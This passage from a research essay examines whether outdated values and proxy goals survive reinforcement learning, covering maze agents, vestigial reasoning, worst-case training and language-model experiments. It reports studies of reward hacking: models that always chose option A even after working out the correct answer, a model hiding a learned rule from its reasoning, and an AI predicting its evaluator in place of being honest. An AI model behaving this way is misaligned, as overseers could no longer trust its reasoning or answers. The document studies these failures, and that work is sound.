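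### Which methods keep the penalty

Developers usually keep the penalty when the reward comes from a model of human preferences. Liu and colleagues explain that the reward model learned from the earlier model's outputs and may become unreliable if the agent moves far from them. This worry largely disappears when a program checks answers against fixed rules, so developers may drop the penalty to save memory and computation.

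Many recent systems for mathematics and other reasoning drop the penalty. *TACLer* (2026) does so to give the model more freedom to improve, and *Aryabhata 2* (2026) because a second copy of the model would not fit in the memory of its two processors. *Aryabhata 2* also leaves out the division by the spread, so errors that barely reduce the reward would arise in its training without the penalty that preserves them or the division that magnifies them.

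Others keep some version of the penalty. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a system for assessing scientific papers, uses a weight of 0.1, as in the table. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies the weight by subject and reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. *ReToolSQL* (2026) lowers the weight from 0.005 to 0.001 and then to zero after 80 steps. This improved accuracy by about 2 per cent over training with no penalty, apparently because the model kept trying varied answers for longer. A temporary penalty may therefore help a new plan by keeping the model from abandoning it before it has succeeded in training.

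The method in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalizes a model for moving away from the version that produced its latest attempts. This steadies training but does not tie the model to its original behavior, because the reference version is updated as the model changes.

The formula only roughly describes what any of these penalties does. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that one way of programming the KL penalty is equivalent to having none, and that the version in GRPO pushes in a somewhat different direction from the intended one. GRPO also normally applies the penalty after dividing rewards by their spread, so in a group with a spread of 0.4, a 0.01 loss in reward counts as 0.025 when weighed against the penalty.

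### What reinforcement learning leaves unchanged in language models

Even without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to where it started. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning without this penalty to supervised training, in which a model imitates worked examples. They trained versions of a 3-billion-weight model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then tested them on unrelated tasks. As the reinforcement learning models improved at the new task, their performance on the old ones hardly changed, while the supervised models got worse at the old tasks as they learned the new one.

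The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. It accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71 per cent in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference between reinforcement learning and supervised training to where the training examples come from. Reinforcement learning reweights answers the model already gives, whereas supervised training can pull it towards answers it would never have given. They also prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards and under certain conditions, reinforcement learning ends at the full-reward policy closest to its starting point.

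This supports the idea that old plans persist when new ones earn the same reward. Rad and colleagues reach a more extreme conclusion with a different model of GRPO, in which the plan that starts out most common among the equally good ones eventually replaces all the others. On either account, a new plan that only equals the old one does not displace it. But the final policy that Shenfeld and colleagues describe excludes any old plan that earns even slightly less than full reward, so their theorem does not support the idea that errors last when they reduce reward only slightly.

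In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of published models before and after reinforcement learning. They found that between 68.5 and 96 per cent had changed by no more than 0.00001. After supervised training, only 6 to 15 per cent were unchanged. The KL penalty made little difference. In one comparison, 69.8 per cent of the weights stayed the same with it and 68.8 per cent without it. When the researchers repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got nearly the same model.

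A large number of unchanged weights is weak evidence that old values survive, because changes to a few weights can alter what all the others do. Rounding can also inflate the number. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the unchanged weights in their own experiments to rounding. When they trained with more precise numbers, the models performed equally well and the unchanged weights disappeared. Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding exaggerates a real tendency for training to leave some weights alone.

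### Reasoning that no longer helps

The reasoning that models write before they answer is a more direct place to look for leftovers. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that much of it is a relic of training. Early on, a certain line of reasoning tends to accompany right answers, so training reinforces both. Later the model learns to reach the answer without that reasoning, but the reasoning stays because it does no harm.

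The post tests this on a model from *Do models say what they learn?*, which trained a chat model with 7 billion weights to judge loan applications by a hidden rule, such as approving every Canadian. The model learned to follow the rule but rarely mentioned it in its reasoning. Its decisions matched the rule 99.5 per cent of the time when it reasoned first. When it had to answer immediately, they matched 73.6 per cent of the time with the original instructions and 81.3 per cent with instructions that did not ask for reasoning.

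The post concludes that the reasoning was mostly unnecessary and blames the drop on the unfamiliar format. That seems too generous. If guessing would match the rule half the time, the model lost between a third and a half of its advantage over guessing. Some of the reasoning may have been a relic, but the test doesn't show that most of it was.

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, ran a larger test on four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. They collected 1,880 correct solutions to mathematics problems, cut each one off after its first step, then after its second, and so on, and made the model answer immediately each time. On average, the model did not need the last 61 to 93 per cent of its steps, depending on the model and the set of problems. On the hardest problems, the range was still 46 to 85 per cent.

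These figures are probably an upper bound on the waste. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, a single step was typically enough, which suggests that the models could often solve the problem with almost no written reasoning. When a different model had to answer from the same shortened reasoning, it could do without only 31 to 60 per cent of the original reasoning. A step that turned out to be unnecessary may also have been a sensible check at the time.

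*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that cutting off reasoning where it became unreadable lowered accuracy by 53 per cent, so text that looks useless may still help the model answer correctly. In *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), the share of steps that did not advance the solution fell from 21.4 to 14.2 per cent after reinforcement learning. Training can remove some useless reasoning, though the comparison does not show what caused the fall.

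Zhai and colleagues attribute the surplus to the reward, which in the usual method depends only on whether the answer is right. They prove that with this reward, a model never does better by stopping sooner. Liu and colleagues found another cause in GRPO, which averages its updates over the length of an answer and so penalises each word less in a long wrong answer than in a short one.

Surplus reasoning of this kind is therefore an old habit that doesn't reduce reward, so its survival is little evidence about whether habits that do reduce reward would survive. A small penalty for each extra word would make it reduce reward slightly. One commenter on *Vestigial reasoning in RL* expected that a strong enough penalty would eliminate most of the useless text, and the post's author agreed that it probably would. This is compatible with the earlier prediction that a needless passage of scheming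 would probably survive a mild penalty, if a mild penalty is too weak to matter within a normal training run.

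## Does training show the cases in which the old value is wrong?

An old value that is disastrous only in rare situations can lose as little reward in training as one that is slightly wrong all the time.

One version of the keys agent spends 0.30 of its time on keys in every maze when 0.20 would be best, so it loses 0.01 each time. A second version behaves perfectly in 99 of 100 mazes and earns nothing in the other, so it also loses 0.01 on average. A third earns nothing in a kind of maze that its training never includes, and it loses nothing until someone puts it in such a maze.

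| Why the loss in training is small | Average loss in training | Loss after halving the gap or the frequency | Loss if every maze is a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap is small | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
| Bad mazes are rare | 0.01 | 0.005 | 1 |
| Bad mazes never occur | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Akerlof and Yellen's argument covers only a small gap between the old value and the best one, where the loss is second-order. When bad cases are rare, the average loss is their frequency multiplied by the loss in each. This average is first-order in the frequency, and it can be small even if each case is very bad.

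Rarity slows gradient descent just as a flat loss does. Suppose the agent recognises mazes with surplus keys and can adjust its behaviour there separately. If such mazes make up a fraction p of training, the average loss is p·d². If p is 0.001, halving the gap d takes about 34,700 steps, the same as for the flattest loss calculated earlier. An error on that flat loss did little harm anywhere, but this agent's loss in each rare maze is a thousand times the average.

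### How a wrong goal can pass as nearly optimal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the problem using a proxy goal, which rewards nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not everywhere. They divide levels, such as individual mazes, into two classes. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. In a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than some amount C short of the best return under the intended goal.

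Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, a share α of training levels are distinguishing, and training accepts any policy within ε of the best average return. Theorem 1 shows that if α is no larger than ε, training can accept a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere.

The proof constructs a policy that always does what is best for the proxy goal. The policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels, and more than C but at most 1 in distinguishing levels. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, so its average training loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance ε. If they make up a share β of levels once the agent is in use, its average loss is more than β·C. With α and ε at 0.02, β at 0.9 and C at 0.5, the policy loses at most 0.02 in training and more than 0.45 afterwards.

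The theorem shows that such a policy would pass, but not that training would produce it. It also takes the tolerance as given, much as the economists did. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use ε to represent finite training. The theorem leaves out Akerlof and Yellen's case, because a maze in which the proxy goal loses a little, but less than C, belongs to neither class.

### How rare is too rare?

The researchers then trained agents in three kinds of maze. In Cheese in the Corner, a mouse earns reward for reaching cheese that usually lies in the top left corner, so going to the corner is a proxy for going to the cheese. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually lies on a dish, so the proxy is going to the dish. Keys and Chests is a new version of the task in which Langosco and colleagues' program hoarded keys.

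The share of distinguishing mazes in training ranged from 0.001 to 10 per cent, with 0 and 100 per cent for comparison. Standard training drew new mazes from the same mixture throughout. In both Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, agents pursued the proxy goal unless distinguishing mazes made up about 10 per cent of training. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1 per cent was enough. The agents that failed still did well in ordinary mazes, and in the distinguishing ones they navigated competently to the corner or the dish.

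These thresholds are surprisingly high. Each round of training ran 256 mazes for 128 steps, so 200 million steps covered roughly 1.6 million mazes. When the cheese could be anywhere in 1 per cent of them, the mouse in Cheese in the Corner met about 16,000 such mazes and still learned to head for the corner. Its average loss in training was at most about 0.01, the same as the near-rational keys agent's, but it could lose nearly all the reward in a maze where the cheese was elsewhere.

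Lost reward doesn't fully explain where the thresholds fall. In Cheese on a Dish, the mouse's view of the maze marked the dish in six layers and the cheese in only one, which made the dish easier to learn from. Reducing the dish to one layer didn't change how much reward the mouse would lose by ignoring the cheese, but standard training then coped fairly well even when distinguishing mazes were rare. Whether a proxy goal survives therefore depends partly on how easily a network learns it, so no single level of tolerated loss would predict it.

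An earlier result had looked more encouraging. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a version of CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin normally lies at the end of the level. Agents trained only on such levels learn to run to the end whether or not the coin is there. Putting the coin elsewhere in 2 per cent of the training levels prevented this. They did not try smaller shares, so the result does not show how much lower the threshold was in that game.

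### Too many keys

Keys and Chests is the closest of the three to an outdated instrumental value, because a key gives no reward by itself. Ordinary mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests. The mouse can open at most three chests in either kind of maze.

In an ordinary maze, every key will open a chest. A mouse that is too eager for keys may collect all three before it turns to the chests, but this only delays some of its reward. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in training, opening a chest 20 steps late lowers its value by about 2 per cent. In a distinguishing maze, seven keys are useless, and the mouse may spend so long collecting them that it runs out of its 128 steps before it has opened all the chests. Overvaluing keys persists both because it does little harm in ordinary mazes and because the mazes where it does more harm are rare.

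No simple score measures how much an agent overvalues keys, so the researchers recorded how many keys the mouse was carrying on average, since more than three could never be useful in a distinguishing maze. Agents that earned little in those mazes tended to carry more keys. This suggests that they overvalued keys, but it doesn't show whether they would have kept collecting them if they had understood that no chests were left.

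The experiment also differs in timing from the case of an outdated value, which was right in an earlier period. Both kinds of maze appeared throughout training, and the agent's valuation of keys was right in most of them. An agent trained only on mazes with plentiful keys had the opposite problem and did worse when keys were scarce.

### What longer training does

If a proxy goal survives only because training is finite, more training should remove it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in Cheese on a Dish, with three runs for each setting. When 0.1 per cent of mazes were distinguishing, continuing standard training past the usual 200 million steps gradually corrected the agents. Extra training helped less as the share fell, and at these lower shares even 1,500 million steps did not bring the agents to the level that most of the methods described below reached in 200 million.

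This partly supports the view that steady pressure removes errors that cause only small losses, but waiting for that to happen can be impractical. If only 0.001 per cent of mazes were distinguishing, 200 million steps would include about 16 of them.

A theory in Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, suggests why the wrong goal tends to come first. It describes an idealised learner that weighs how much reward a policy loses against how complex the policy is. Early on, it favours a simple policy that loses more. With enough data, it switches to a more complex one that loses less. The switch comes after n attempts, where

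n / log n = (difference in complexity) / (difference in regret)

Suppose going to the cheese is 10 units more complex than going to the corner, and going to the corner earns nothing in distinguishing mazes. The difference in regret then equals the share of distinguishing mazes. With a share of 10 per cent, the learner switches after about 650 attempts, with 1 per cent after about 9,100, and with 0.1 per cent after about 117,000. With no distinguishing mazes, it never switches.

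Elliott and colleagues looked for these stages in a simplified version of Cheese in the Corner without inner walls. In one run, the cheese was in the corner in only about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The mouse still began by moving up or left at random. It then headed reliably for the top left, passing through the cheese where it could, and later went straight to the cheese. At each change, its regret fell suddenly and the estimated complexity of its policy rose. The sequence fits the theory, but nobody has yet worked out how closely real gradient training follows the idealised learner, so the numbers of attempts above are only illustrations.

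### Training on the worst cases

A developer can search for rare mazes instead of waiting for them to turn up. Theorem 2 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues concerns training in which an adversary always picks the mixture of levels where the agent's regret is greatest. If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is best in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every mixture, including the one it meets in use. They also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best on every mixture has a worst-case regret within ε of the minimum.

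The adversary would quickly expose the keys agent that fails in one maze out of 100 by showing it only bad mazes, which would raise its average loss from 0.01 to 1. But it could not raise the loss of the agent that spends 0.30 of its time on keys everywhere, because that agent loses 0.01 on every mixture of mazes. Training on worst cases therefore increases the loss from rare errors but not from near-rational ones.

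The practical methods only approximate this adversary. One keeps a store of 4,096 mazes with high estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. Another, called ACCEL, also generates slightly altered versions of the stored mazes. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods worked when 1 per cent of mazes were distinguishing, while standard training needed 10 per cent. When ACCEL had the exact regret of each maze, it worked in all three environments at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001 per cent.

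Without any distinguishing mazes, these methods failed too, because they had none to select. ACCEL succeeded when starting with none only if it could turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. So someone has to supply the missing cases, or at least a way to generate them.

ACCEL's worst failure came in Keys and Chests when it had to estimate regret, where it did worse than standard training. The program estimates how much an agent is losing in a maze by subtracting the agent's current return from the highest return it has ever earned there. When keys are plentiful and chests are few, an agent is unlikely to earn a high return by luck, so one that always collects too many keys may never do much better than it does now. Its estimated regret then stays low, and the program may not keep the maze, even though the maze is evidence that the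 agent overvalues keys.

The exact calculation avoids this by comparing 21,600 possible orders for collecting the keys and opening the chests. That is feasible for three chests, but few real tasks allow anything similar. Low reward is no substitute for regret when choosing mazes. When the researchers tried it in Cheese in the Corner, usually about 80 per cent of the stored mazes had walls that made the cheese impossible to reach.

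All of this assumes that the reward is right in the rare cases. If the reward itself treats a means as an end, as in Marklund and colleagues' example, regret calculated from that reward will not show the error.

### When the bad case never occurs

Carlsmith's gold-coin example, in which nothing else in training is gold, belongs in the bottom row of the table. More intense training can't remove a goal that incurs no training loss, but more varied training could.

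Carlsmith calls adding such variety "mundane" adversarial training because it covers only situations that developers can set up. They can put gold cupcakes in front of a model, but it is harder to find out what the model would do if it were no longer under their control, or if the date really were ten years later.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls the problem goal-environment ambiguity, meaning that two goals produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. It shows that when an evaluator judges an AI's answers to train it to be honest, the AI may learn to predict the evaluator instead, even if every judgement in training is correct. The difference would appear only when the evaluator made a mistake.

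### A new goal after an old one

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) more closely matches how a value becomes outdated, because its agents learned one goal and then another. An agent was first rewarded for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, and then, in a second stage, usually for reaching a different object. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. The researchers then put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one the agent reached first.

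Features of the first goal kept much of their value after the second stage. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. The same pattern appeared across the 96 agents trained in two stages without other objects in the mazes.

Brown and Young explain this with a simple model. The agent gives a value to each colour and shape, and an object's value, v, is the sum of the two. When the goal is the only object in the maze, the probability of going to it is

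e^v / (1 + e^v)

The value of an object that is absent does not appear in the formula, so training has no slope along which to change it.

Suppose training raises the value of each goal to 4, all features are equally easy to learn, and changing one feature's value leaves the others alone. Training on a blue diamond gives blue and diamond a value of 2 each. Training on a red cross then gives red and cross a value of 2 each, while blue and diamond stay at 2. The agent still values a blue diamond at 4, as much as the red cross it has just learned to seek.

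If the old and new goals share a feature, the agent can even end up valuing the old goal's other feature more than the new one's. After training on a red diamond, red and diamond are worth 2 each, so a red cross is already worth 2. Training needs to add only 2 more to bring it to 4, and it splits this equally between red and cross. Red rises to 3 and cross to 1, while diamond stays at 2. The agent will then prefer a blue diamond to a blue cross, although its latest training rewarded crosses. The real agents showed a similar effect. The shared feature grew stronger, and the new one stayed weaker than it otherwise would have.

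When the model includes another object, that object's value enters the formula. Choosing it loses reward, so training lowers the value of its features. This pressure weakens as the agent chooses the object less often. If the agent values both objects at 4, it picks the wrong one about half the time, but if the wrong one's value has fallen to 0, it does so less than 2 per cent of the time. An old value can therefore stop affecting behaviour in training before it has disappeared.

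The fitted model predicted the preferred object in about 88 per cent of clear cases. A version that used only the latest stage did noticeably worse, which supports the claim that old values persist. But the networks were small, with one run for each training history. The objects also earned reward directly, so the experiment concerns old goals in general and provides little evidence about whether means turn into ends.

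### Always answering A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran the closest test in language models, reported in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models on 1,266 of them with GRPO. The correct answer was always option A, so a model could earn full reward for its answers either by solving the problems or by choosing A, even though every reward was accurate.

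They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the correct answers in random positions. Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights chose A 99 per cent of the time and got about 26 per cent right, close to chance. When trained on shuffled answers instead, the same model got about 67 per cent right. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, also mostly chose A, but the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems. Choosing A and solving the problems had earned the same reward in training, so something other than lost reward must have determined which strategy a model used.

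Some models worked out the right answer and chose A anyway. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a second model used as a judge found this in 66 per cent of cases. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number in the reasoning, found it in 19 per cent. This resembles an agent collecting a key after working out that the key is useless, although choosing A is a simpler habit than valuing an object.

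Mishra and colleagues next trained the models for 200 more steps with the answers shuffled, which made the old habit wrong three times out of four. The 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 almost entirely stopped contradicting its own reasoning. The 1.5-billion-weight version still did so in 18 to 25 per cent of cases on average, depending on the check. Near-rationality can't explain why the smaller model continued, because the habit now lost it a great deal of reward. A model that almost always chooses A may have produced too few other answers for training to reinforce, or 200 steps may have been too few.

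The habit had also spread to subjects outside the training, where it was harder to remove. On 50 questions about subjects such as biology and management, two of the retrained runs of the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 still chose A about 84 per cent of the time. Two runs of a 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 did so 76 and 72 per cent of the time. The retraining contained only mathematics, so it never directly penalised the habit in other subjects. The percentages are rough because there were so few questions, and some models had not fully recovered on mathematics either. Even so, a developer who checked only mathematics could have missed much of the remaining habit.

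### A key without a door

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested whether a useless key attracts a language model not trained on the task. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, saw a whole grid as text and had to guide an agent across it to a goal in as few steps as possible. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

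The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, though about 97 per cent of its moves were optimal and it reached the goal in nearly 99 per cent of runs. Of its non-optimal moves, 75 per cent took it towards the key. That figure is less striking than it first appears, because a wrong move chosen at random would also often lead towards the key.

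In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. It therefore collected the key more often when doing so required no detour, as near-rationality would predict. But it may have preferred that path for other reasons, and the two grids differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

This is the same behaviour as in the maze experiments, in a much more capable system. It shows that a means can attract an agent even when the agent can see that the means is useless, but it doesn't show that training left an outdated value behind. Arghal and colleagues only conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. They did not observe its training, so they could not tell whether keys had once earned it reward or whether later training had made them useless.

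A simpler explanation is that the model may have been following its instructions too readily, with no lasting attachment to keys. Even when the grid had no door, the instructions explained how keys and doors work and stated that the model must pick up the key before it could open a door.
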